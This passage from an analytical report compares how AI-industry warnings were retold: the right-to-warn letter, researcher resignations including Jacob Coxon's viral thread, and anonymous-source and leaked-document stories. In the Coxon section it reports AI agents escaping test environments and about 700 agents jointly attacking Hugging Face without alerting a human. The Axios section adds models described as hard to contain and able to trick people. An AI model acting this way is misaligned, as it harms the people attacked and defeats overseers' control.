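Other reports got the numbers wrong. Robson wrote that 11 staff members had signed, which is the number of signatories from OpenAI alone. Roose described a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees, although the published letter lists 11. He may have been counting the people who organised the campaign, or two may have signed late.

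### A conditional request

The fourth principle was the most contentious because it would protect people who publish confidential information. Its conditions were the signatories' main concession to the companies, and several later versions left them out.

| Version | How it describes the request | Keeps "after other processes have failed"? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | No retaliation for publicly sharing confidential information about risks, once other processes have failed | Yes |
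| Axios | The same, in the letter's words | Yes |
| VentureBeat | No retaliation for sharing such information "following failure of other reporting methods" | Yes |
| TechRepublic | "An end to whistleblower retaliation" | No |
| Whistleblower Network News | "Avoid retaliation against whistleblowers who go public" | No |
| NZ Herald (Roose) | An end to non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements | No |
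| Grassley | AI companies should "exempt employees from their NDAs" | No |

Roose and Grassley made the request sound much broader than it was. The signatories did not want companies to abolish non-disclosure agreements, and the third principle expressly lets companies protect trade secrets. A company could easily refuse a general exemption from confidentiality, but it might have to think harder about the actual proposal, which would let it keep most disclosures out of the newspapers by first setting up an adequate channel for reporting concerns.

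The letter itself, however, does not explain who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed. If employees decide for themselves, the condition protects companies less than it seems to.

### Words from an email, in a letter from Congress

On 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent Altman a long list of questions about whistleblowers and conflicts of interest. They wrote that a group of current and former OpenAI employees had published an open letter "last month" announcing that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" (Office of Senator Warren, 2024).

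Those words come from an email that Kokotajlo sent to his team when he resigned in April 2024, which Roose quoted in the Times, and do not appear in the open letter. Warren and Trahan's footnote cites Roose's article, where the email and the open letter appear a few paragraphs apart, so someone in their offices probably took the quotation from the article without opening the letter. The mistake presented one man's reason for leaving as the view of a whole group, including four people who still worked at OpenAI. The date was also wrong, because the open letter appeared in June.

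Kokotajlo had told reporters much the same thing, saying he had "lost hope" that OpenAI would act responsibly. Other signatories may well have agreed with him. But Neel Nanda and Ramana Kumar signed as Google DeepMind insiders, and nothing in the text commits them to a judgement about OpenAI.

In other respects, Warren and Trahan followed the evidence closely. OpenAI had told senators that its employee handbook let staff report to any government agency, while the SEC complaint alleged that employees' contracts restricted this. Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or the contracts would prevail if they conflicted. They also asked how many reports the integrity hotline had received since March 2024, and how many had reached the board. These figures would have shown whether the hotline worked, which OpenAI's public statements had not.

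### How much was new

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the day the letter appeared, complained that the letter revealed very little. The only specific allegation the article found was in Kokotajlo's interview. It criticised "opaque open letters" whose signatories did not connect their fears to particular products or decisions, or explain what safe development would look like.

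The signatories wrote in the letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. Platformer acknowledged that this might explain why the charges seemed thin. It is a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing incidents, because OpenAI's May reversal had freed most former staff to criticise the company but not to reveal its secrets. But an outsider cannot tell from the letter whether a signatory is withholding something alarming or has nothing to withhold. Confidentiality also does not explain why the signatories wrote so little about safe development, which they could have described in general terms.

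Kokotajlo's willingness to lose money is better evidence of sincerity. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers and was prepared to give up vested equity he valued at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. That makes it much harder to believe he was exaggerating for gain, though it does not make his forecasts any more accurate.

Kokotajlo's one specific allegation proved stronger than it first looked. He told Roose that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had heard that Microsoft lacked approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Platformer mentioned this denial, and the NZ Herald's reprint still includes the denial without a correction.

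In August, Warren and Trahan wrote that Microsoft had reversed its denial. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes a GPT-4 test in India without the committee's approval. In 2026 Madhyamam reported that Microsoft had confirmed that the test used GPT-4 after a New Yorker investigation, although the congressional letter had described the reversal almost two years earlier. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and he was right that the test had used GPT-4. Many readers of the early coverage would have thought that Microsoft had refuted his only checkable claim.

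### What people gain and lose by signing together

A joint letter protects people who could not safely speak alone. Four current OpenAI employees signed this one anonymously, and OpenAI could not dismiss 13 signatories as one disgruntled former colleague. But a joint letter is also less detailed, because everyone has to accept the same wording, and describing an incident that only one team witnessed could identify the anonymous signatories. This letter therefore contains no dates, products or events, and reporters who wanted them turned to Kokotajlo. This helps to explain why people kept attributing his views to the whole group.

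The signatures also do not show what each of the 13 people had seen. The Google employees who petitioned against Project Maven did not need to give such detail, because they were asking one company to drop one contract, whereas the right-to-warn signatories were asking several companies to change their rules because of dangers that readers could not examine.

A court brief can combine a joint statement with individual testimony. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). Their brief, filed by Lessig, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration in his own name alleging that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of company practices (Fortune, 2025). Readers could see that this accusation was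 Markov's and that he now worked for Anthropic, a competitor. But the brief supported one side in a dispute between business rivals, and OpenAI had just countersued Musk for allegedly trying to slow it down for his own benefit.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 also published a joint letter, but their names were public and each had separately described losing their job. The six anonymous signatories of 2024 gave no such accounts, and readers cannot tell whether any of them had worked on safety or seen a dangerous decision first-hand.

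## Resignation statements and how they spread, from 2024 to 2026

A researcher who resigns in public can choose the wording without needing co-signatories to agree, and a social media post can reach readers before any reporter rewrites it. Between May 2024 and September 2026, four researchers who left OpenAI or Anthropic publicly explained why. Jacob Coxon's explanation had more than 20 times as many recorded views as any of the others, although he revealed few new facts.

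### Four reasons for leaving

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The claim about computing power could be checked against OpenAI's records, whereas his view of the company's priorities was a judgement.

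Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted his resignation letter on X on 9 February 2026. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" and his remark about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The warning was about several crises, not only AI, and he included himself among those who struggled to act on their values. The article's opening sentence applies the remark about values only to Anthropic, and its headline calls him the company's "Safety Head", although he led one team.

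Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week and explained why in a guest essay for the New York Times. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising based on what people had confided to the chatbot could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. She also feared that the company might already be bending its principles to keep people using ChatGPT.

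Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had left Anthropic, which he had joined from OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and Coxon feared that systems able to improve themselves would become superintelligent before anyone knew how to control them.

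| Statement | Channel | Main complaint | Inside information offered | Highest reported views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Posts on X | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | His team ran short of computing power | 6.1 million, reported in September 2026 |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Letter shared on X | The world faces several crises, and people struggle to act on their values | General impressions of Anthropic | Over 7 million |
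| Hitzig, February 2026 | Newspaper essay | Advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users | Her view of OpenAI's incentives | No published count |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Seven posts on X and a newspaper exclusive | Two companies are racing towards AI they cannot control | Senior staff express more fear in private than in public | 169 million on 13 September 2026 |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, calls Leike's statement "nearly identical" to Coxon's. The statements overlap, but Leike objected to how one company treated its safety staff, while Coxon objected to the whole AI race. Lichtenberg's list of earlier departures and mass statements leaves out Hitzig, whose complaint was the narrowest of the four and probably the easiest for a regulator to investigate.

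### What a view count measures

X adds a view whenever a logged-in user's screen displays a post, whether or not the user reads it. Someone who sees the post on a phone and again on a laptop can be counted twice, so the view count cannot show how many people or accounts saw it. Some reporters nevertheless treated views as people or accounts. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Lichtenberg wrote of over 100 million accounts.

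The numbers also depend on when they were recorded. Coxon's first post got nearly 76 million views overnight, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, a trade article for publicists. It had over 115 million on 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and over 150 million by the following afternoon, when Forlini (2026) wrote about it. On 13 September, the software blogger paddo counted 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

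Lichtenberg reported that Sharma's letter got about one million views and 5,000 reposts in the first 48 hours, while The Deep Dive reported more than seven million views. Both can be right if the second count came later. But paddo repeated the one million figure without mentioning the 48-hour limit, which makes the letter look less widely seen than it was.

At about two days old, Coxon's post had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's letter. The ratio to Leike's total is about 28. The engagement figures point the other way:

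164,000 / 169,000,000 ≈ 1 repost per 1,000 views for Coxon,

5,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 repost per 200 views for Sharma.

Sharma's early viewers were therefore about five times as likely to share his letter as Coxon's viewers were to share Coxon's post. Many of Sharma's viewers probably followed him or worked in AI, whereas X was showing Coxon's post to people with no particular interest in the subject.

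Coxon's counts are all for the first of his seven posts. His most quoted line, that the people building AI think it could kill everyone, is in the third post, and his proposed remedy is in the sixth. Someone who saw only the first post learned that he had resigned and that he thought both companies were gambling with people's lives, but not what he wanted anyone to do.

### From the exclusive to Amodei's reply

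The main events took less than a week:

- Just before 8 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 8 September, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about the resignation. The time comes from The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that ran a hostile opinion piece about Coxon.
- Eighteen minutes after the article, according to paddo, Coxon posted his thread.
- Within another 15 minutes, three people from AI policy groups had shared it with comments of their own. MindStudio's *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post*, an article on a software vendor's blog, puts the general counsel of Encode AI at about six minutes and Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known signatory of the right-to-warn letter, at about ten.
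- Overnight, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was already quoting him at 3.33 a.m. Eastern time. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon, and Benton called his account "broadly accurate".
- On Wednesday 9 September Coxon spoke to Axios and Fox News. Interviews with CNN, Wired, TIME and NPR appeared around the same time or soon afterwards.
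- On Thursday Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.
- On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

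ContentGrip reports that the colleagues spoke up after Coxon told Axios about the equity he gave up, but Stanciuc's article shows that Hubinger, at least, had replied hours before that interview.

Amodei agreed with Coxon mostly about the danger. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of temporarily halting model improvements. Coxon also thought that private companies should not launch such systems on their own authority. In paddo's summary, Amodei's plan lets Anthropic choose its own pace and invites outside evaluators to watch. Someone who heard only that Amodei agreed with Coxon would miss both differences.

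### What Coxon disclosed and what he asserted

Apart from his resignation, Coxon's main disclosure was his claim that many executives and senior researchers at the companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He named nobody and described no particular conversation, so a reader could check this only by asking the executives and researchers themselves.

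The rest was mostly warnings. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, and he judged that neither company was acting responsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe.

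In his most famous sentence, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Hubinger and Marks could corroborate this claim about what developers believe because they are developers themselves. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the belief is correct, since they work in the same industry and have probably heard many of the same arguments. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, also saw a meaningful risk of catastrophe. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone.

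Hubinger also used a longer timescale than Coxon's post. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, while Coxon had written about the end of this decade. In the summary attached to his article, paddo changed Hubinger's estimate to "over 10% this decade", which shortens the period by about six years. Marks was closer to Coxon's timescale, writing that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

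The most informative admission came from Hubinger, who wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for the alignment of superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to achieve it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic had no plan and was not on a path to finding one, dropping "yet" and "clearly". She also called the statement unprompted, although Hubinger was responding to Coxon. His full comment, as quoted by The Daily Wire, added that he thought the risk from present models was low, which many readers who had just learned of the summer's AI break-ins would have wanted to know.

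### What changed in the retelling

Axios used the word "whistleblower" for Coxon in its headline, and The Daily Wire, MindStudio and David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, also used it. The word fits in the broad sense that Coxon reported what he saw as a danger, but it also suggests that he had exposed misconduct, and he had told Axios that he had not seen any safety being compromised at Anthropic. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's planned share offering must wait until someone could investigate "the claims of the whistleblower". Coxon had not alleged a particular act to investigate, though an investigator could interview Anthropic's staff about their fears.

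Accounts differed more on how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic than on any other detail. In his first post, he wrote that he had spent three years doing pretraining research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". The total is accurate, but a reader could easily assume he had spent a substantial period at each company. The headline on Huamani's report attributed all three years to Anthropic, referring to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", though the text below it mentioned both companies.

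Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees had to stay for six before any equity vested. The Daily Wire said he had been there for five months at most and complained that the Journal had not mentioned his short stay until its tenth paragraph. According to paddo, the Daily Caller reported that he had joined in July, while some critics said he had stayed for six weeks. A July start contradicts Coxon's account, because he would have left after about ten weeks at most, with more than three months to go before his equity vested instead of two.

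His short stay limits what he could have observed at Anthropic. It matters less for what he wrote about OpenAI, which he had joined in 2023. He worked on pretraining at both companies, not on a safety team.

Coxon's proposed remedy was lost or distorted in some accounts. In the sixth post he wrote that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Forlini's article criticized Coxon for not answering the most essential question, what people were supposed to do about the danger, although he had given a tentative answer. Later versions made that answer firmer. In a closing summary, paddo wrote that Coxon floated a temporary ban, leaving out the "may" and the "such as". Some politicians who welcomed the warning called for much broader measures, including a ban on superintelligence itself.

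The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also asked other researchers to consider using "this moment to call for different conditions". NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) was unusual in quoting his optimism. He thought that warning shots such as the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down. Coverage that left this out made him sound more fatalistic than he was.

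Some changes made the warning less alarming. Huamani wrote that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life", which is milder than Coxon's claim about both the number of people and the severity of the danger. Other errors had no obvious slant. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) called Coxon an engineer and dated his posts to Monday instead of Tuesday. MindStudio called him "Jacob Kaczynski" throughout, using the surname of the Unabomber. Readers could find several of Coxon's original posts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) or on X.

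### The dispute over coordination

Parker Thayer, a researcher who writes about political funding, argued on X that the thread was "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Elon Musk, who owns X and a competing AI company, replied by calling it a "psy op" for lack of a better term.

Thayer's argument was about who had shared the thread first and who paid for their organisations. The three earliest people to share it with comments worked for Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project. Thayer traced money to all three from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, through grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund:

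- over $2.5 million to the AI Futures Project since 2024
- $516,000 to Encode AI in 2025
- $2 million to the AI Policy Institute, which is affiliated with the AI Policy Network.

According to MindStudio, a fourth early sharer worked for Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor. MindStudio also reported that Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 funded by Moskovitz's philanthropy.

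Thayer asked what the odds were that all three organisations would have the same donor. The answer depends on how many groups of this kind Tallinn supports. If he funds four in five of the groups likely to share such a post, the chance that three picked at random would all have his money is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

or about one in two. If he funds only one in five, it is 0.2³, or less than 1%. Thayer's argument, as The Daily Wire quotes it, does not give this proportion. Tallinn and Moskovitz are major donors to work on AI risk, so the true figure could well be high, and the shared funding would then be weak evidence of a plan.

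The speed is better evidence that someone knew in advance. Coxon's account had almost no earlier activity, so few people would have found the thread by chance. But the Journal's article had been online for 18 minutes, which gave anyone who followed AI policy a reason to look for the thread. Kokotajlo may also have known Coxon personally, since both worked at OpenAI in 2023 and early 2024.

Other claims about Coxon's past became more exaggerated as they were repeated. The writer Brian Chau found Coxon's photograph on the website of Newspeak, a London organisation that MindStudio described as running a fellowship on information and democracy. The Daily Wire called Newspeak a specialist in influence campaigns and concluded that Coxon was, or had been, "a political operative", though a photograph on a website does not show that.

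On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a publicity firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, a forum post by SmokingJoe (2026), preserves the site's summary of the report. One anonymous source, who Pirate Wires said had direct knowledge, said that DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known AI safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The summary includes no reply from Coxon or the firm.

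Pirate Wires contrasted this with Coxon's insistence that he was not working with any third-party organisation. In The Daily Wire's narrower account, he said no when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had coordinated his resignation with any third party. If DEY. started handling requests only after the thread had spread, he could have answered Baier truthfully. But if the firm was booking Soares's interviews beforehand, as a single anonymous source claims, someone there knew what was coming, and the denial is much harder to believe.

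The timing of the Journal's exclusive suggests that Coxon and the newspaper had agreed when each would publish, which paddo called an ordinary embargo. An embargo affects when readers hear about a concern, and a publicist affects who hears about it and from whom. Frances Haugen used both, and her documents were still genuine. To show that Coxon had fabricated his concern, critics would need evidence that he did not believe what he wrote, or that someone had paid him to write it. Neither Thayer nor Pirate Wires produced any, and colleagues still working at Anthropic said they shared his fears.

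A hidden publicist would still matter, because viewers who watched Coxon and Soares on the same day might have thought the two had spoken up independently. If Coxon misled Baier about outside help, viewers would also have good reason to doubt other things he said about himself, such as the equity he gave up, but they would not have the same reason to doubt what Hubinger wrote under his own name.

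Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, replied that no artificial campaign could produce over 100 million views in a day. If one could, it argued, the industry would have bought itself a better image. The newsletter also described a clearer case of concealed promotion, in which marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to amplify a pro-industry group's messages about the threat from China. The people who first shared Coxon's thread used their own names, and their employers disclose their funding.

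### Why this one spread

According to paddo, the statement spread because senior staff agreed with it, whereas earlier resignations met silence from inside the company. The timing is consistent with this, since Hubinger replied on the first night. The pattern also resembles the sudden clusters of criticism that Kuran's theory of hidden views predicts. But in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. That letter had nothing like the same effect, according to Lichtenberg. Agreement among insiders was therefore not enough to make a warning spread this far, though a blunt reply from a named manager may be easier to share than a list of signatures.

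Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", and pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had reported escapes by their own systems. Outside investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, less than two weeks before he resigned. According to NPR, about 700 agents had followed one leader into the attack and none had alerted a human. Leike and Sharma had no such event to point to. The incidents help explain why September 2026 was a better moment than February, but other people's warnings that September did not reach 169 million views.

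Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against data centres. In polls from Gallup and from the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed having one built nearby. This opposition is less closely tied to Coxon's post, because people can oppose a data centre without fearing extinction. They may object over electricity bills, which worried 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey.

Publicity work probably helped at the start. The exclusive gave the story a respected newspaper's backing, and the first people to share the thread brought it to an interested audience. The first 76 million views came overnight, before he had given any television interviews, so even if Pirate Wires is right about DEY., booking those interviews would have prolonged the attention more than created it. Obsolete's argument is a good reason to doubt that publicists produced all the views, but a small push can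 be enough to start a story that then spreads without them.

Anthropic and OpenAI were planning share offerings, which gave business reporters a reason to follow the story. The Next Web reported that Anthropic expected to start marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest. But the offerings seem unlikely to explain why ordinary users shared a post about human extinction.

The writing may have mattered as well. Michael, who rejected the warning, said all the fears had come together in "one well-written tweet". Coxon's first post named two companies and made a plain accusation in four short sentences, while Sharma's letter covered several crises. Lichtenberg says luck may also have played a part. Once enough people have visibly shared a post, others copy them, so a small early advantage can decide which of several similar warnings spreads widely.

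The statement most plausibly spread because of a combination of the summer's incidents, its blunt wording, a well-prepared launch and quick agreement from people inside Anthropic, but nobody can say how much each contributed. X could narrow this down by publishing when the views occurred and which shares they came from.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think that warnings like Coxon's help the companies they are aimed at. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because AI companies need investors to believe that they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and saying that it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. He points out that the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments made similar claims, and that hundreds of billions of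 dollars of investment followed.

The Daily Wire went further, claiming that Anthropic had probably used Coxon to frighten the public into accepting regulation that would shut out its competitors. Critics had made a similar charge before he resigned. Three weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had again accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he was using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. MindStudio was suspicious of the funding but found no direct evidence that Anthropic had organised the post. It would also have been a considerable risk for the company to have a former employee accuse it of gambling with lives while it was preparing to sell shares.

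In answer, Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," because he had left two months before any of his equity vested. Axios did not report how much the equity was worth. At the median engineer's pay that Ganz and Koch cite, six months of Anthropic equity would be worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000, though Coxon's package may have been very different. Kokotajlo had been prepared to give up about ten times that estimate in equity that had already vested.

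The sacrifice is reasonable evidence that he was not trying to raise the price of Anthropic's shares. But he still held equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if frightening people about AI makes AI companies more valuable, although he had accused OpenAI in the same sentence. The Daily Wire noted that nobody outside knew how large his holding was.

His finances don't settle Serazio's argument, because Serazio wrote that such warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. That is a claim about customers and investors, but Serazio offers no measurement of how either group responded. Some people in business believe the opposite. In the same August article in Fortune, another critic of Amodei complained that his warnings were feeding public hostility to AI and opposition to data centres. Both effects could be real, since the warnings could impress investors and also alarm people who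 live near data centres.

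## Reports built on anonymous sources and leaked AI company documents

Jacob Coxon signed his warning, but many insiders will talk to reporters only if they aren't named. Readers who don't have an insider's own words can still compare the first article with later retellings, and a leaked document with the coverage of it.

### From private conversations to a published claim

Reporters usually know who their anonymous sources are and can judge how they got their information. The description of the source that they agree to publish has to give readers a reason to believe the source without letting the employer identify them. "People familiar with the matter" is a common compromise, but it can include people who only heard about the matter secondhand. Describing a source as having "direct knowledge" should rule out hearsay.

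One article can use several such descriptions for different claims. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios exclusive from 24 November, attributes its main points as follows:

- "More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates" support the main claim, that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their unreleased models.
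- Sources "inside and outside those companies" described a debate about whether to train new models at all.
- "Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the implications" of a release said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.
- "Multiple" employees said they felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.
- One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

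The figure of two dozen people applies only to the main claim. Mills did not say how many of them worked at either company, or how many confirmed each of the other points.

If a source hands over a document, her memory and motives matter less. Either way, the company learns from the reporter's request for comment that somebody has talked, and it may change the practice before the story is published.

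| Story | Evidence | Main claim | Company's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, April 2025 | Eight people | OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days | Automation had made testing more efficient | Attention from Congress, but no reported return to longer tests |
| Reuters, August 2025 | An internal document of more than 200 pages | Meta's rules let chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children | The document was genuine, but these passages were errors | Meta removed the passages, and a senator opened an investigation |
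| Axios, November 2026 | More than two dozen people | Many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think unreleased models are unsafe to release | Both companies pointed to precautions that could slow them down | Other outlets retold the story within hours |

### Eight people on OpenAI's testing

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers far less time than before. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on the financial site Investing.com, mentions both staff and groups that assess the company's models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, while testers had only days to assess its new model, o3.

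Some complaints were more technical. OpenAI had committed to misuse tests in which it trains a model further on material such as biological data to find out how dangerous someone could make it. According to the newspaper, the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model, instead of the version it released.

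OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests saved time. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Outsiders could partly check the complaint about misuse tests. As The Decoder pointed out, OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model described such a result only for the older GPT-4o. The complaint about testing time depended much more on the eight sources. METR, the non-profit evaluator, gave it some support by stating publicly that it had received an early version of another model, GPT-4.5, only a week before release. This doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had. Readers also cannot tell whether anyone from METR was among the eight, in which case its public statement would partly repeat the newspaper's evidence.

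When OpenAI released o3, it reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and that the model did not reach the "High" risk threshold in any of three categories. This does not address the sources' complaint that short tests miss things. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases, testers said that some dangerous capabilities of an earlier model had come to light only two months into its six-month testing period.

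One source, a current tester, called the shorter schedule "reckless". City AM's headline, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, applied the word to OpenAI's whole drive to develop AI. The quotation marks show that the word was somebody's opinion, but the headline doesn't indicate that it came from one person out of eight. AIWI presents the cut from months to days as fact and leaves out OpenAI's answer about checkpoints.

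### A document that Meta confirmed

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who had first worked with Frances Haugen. He had obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what Meta's staff and contractors should accept from its chatbots. According to AIWI, the source was an anonymous Meta employee, but the Reuters article, which Global News republished, is about the document, so readers don't have to trust that person's account of events.

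Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* quotes the central passage of Meta's rules, which allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Horwitz also reported that the rules forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, and that they included a note that the standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers.

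Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent questions earlier that month. Reuters's questions had therefore led Meta to change the rules before the public heard about them. Other passages that Reuters had asked about stayed in force. Meta declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders could not check the revision.

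Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". The document recorded approval from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. They could have approved 200 pages without reading every example closely, so Stone may have been right that nobody intended the rule. But the record of approval makes it hard to blame one careless employee, and an anonymous source's recollection would not have established that as firmly.

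The document showed what Meta permitted, not how often its chatbots did it. Several later versions blurred this difference or strengthened the wording:

- Salon (2025) told readers that Meta's guidelines had permitted "sexual conversations with minors", although the document's words were "romantic or sensual" and Meta said its policies prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors.
- The day after the Reuters story, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation. The heading of Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025) accuses Meta of "Training its AI Chatbots to Target Children", which turns a permission into a deliberate plan.
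- The same press release puts quotation marks around the words "permissible for chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" and attributes them to Meta's document. They are Reuters' paraphrase.

Hawley worded his letter to Meta more carefully than its heading. He wrote that "reports indicate" Meta had approved rules that "would allow" such exchanges, although he merged two of the document's examples into one remark about an eight-year-old. He also requested material Reuters had not been able to publish, including every version of the standards and records showing who changed them, when and why. That material could settle whether the rule was an oversight.

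Senator Edward Markey, who had already written to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in September 2023, also sent a new letter. His office cites Horwitz's article and a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companion chatbots at least once. As with Haugen's documents, the leak gave a politician new evidence for an existing concern. AIWI also lists a letter from 44 state attorneys general to AI companies, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and changes to Meta's chatbot policies for teenagers. These results were much clearer than those of the testing story, probably in part because Meta could not dispute the text, though a story about children would have attracted politicians anyway.

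### One Axios exclusive and its retellings

Mills based the Axios story on what sources told her about other people's beliefs, not on a document. The sources described debates in which "many employees" had lost confidence that the companies could release the models safely. Some sources may also have been describing their own views, but her wording does not show how many.

Mills also reported that some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources said the models had become "difficult, if not impossible" to contain or control in internal tests. She named no model and gave no test result at that point, so an outside specialist would have had nothing to examine.

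Axios used three headlines for the story. The browser-tab and social media versions both said that employees "fear" the models are too unsafe to release. The one above the article read "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release". The word "ever" is stronger than Mills's first sentence and excludes the view of insiders who expected a fix. "Sound alarm" also suggests that employees had spoken publicly, when they had spoken privately or other people had described their views.

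| Version | Who holds the view | The view | How surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills, opening sentence | "Many employees", according to more than two dozen sources | The companies can't safely release the models | A belief that others report |
| Axios, main headline | "AI employees" | "Too powerful to ever release" | An alarm, with no "fear" or "believe" |
| Raw Story, headline, same day | "AI staffers" | "Too dangerous to release" | Secret terror |
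| Marcus, same day | "Dozens of employees" | No particular belief | Panic |
| Slashdot, headline, 25 November | "Employees" | "Too unsafe to ever release" | Fear |
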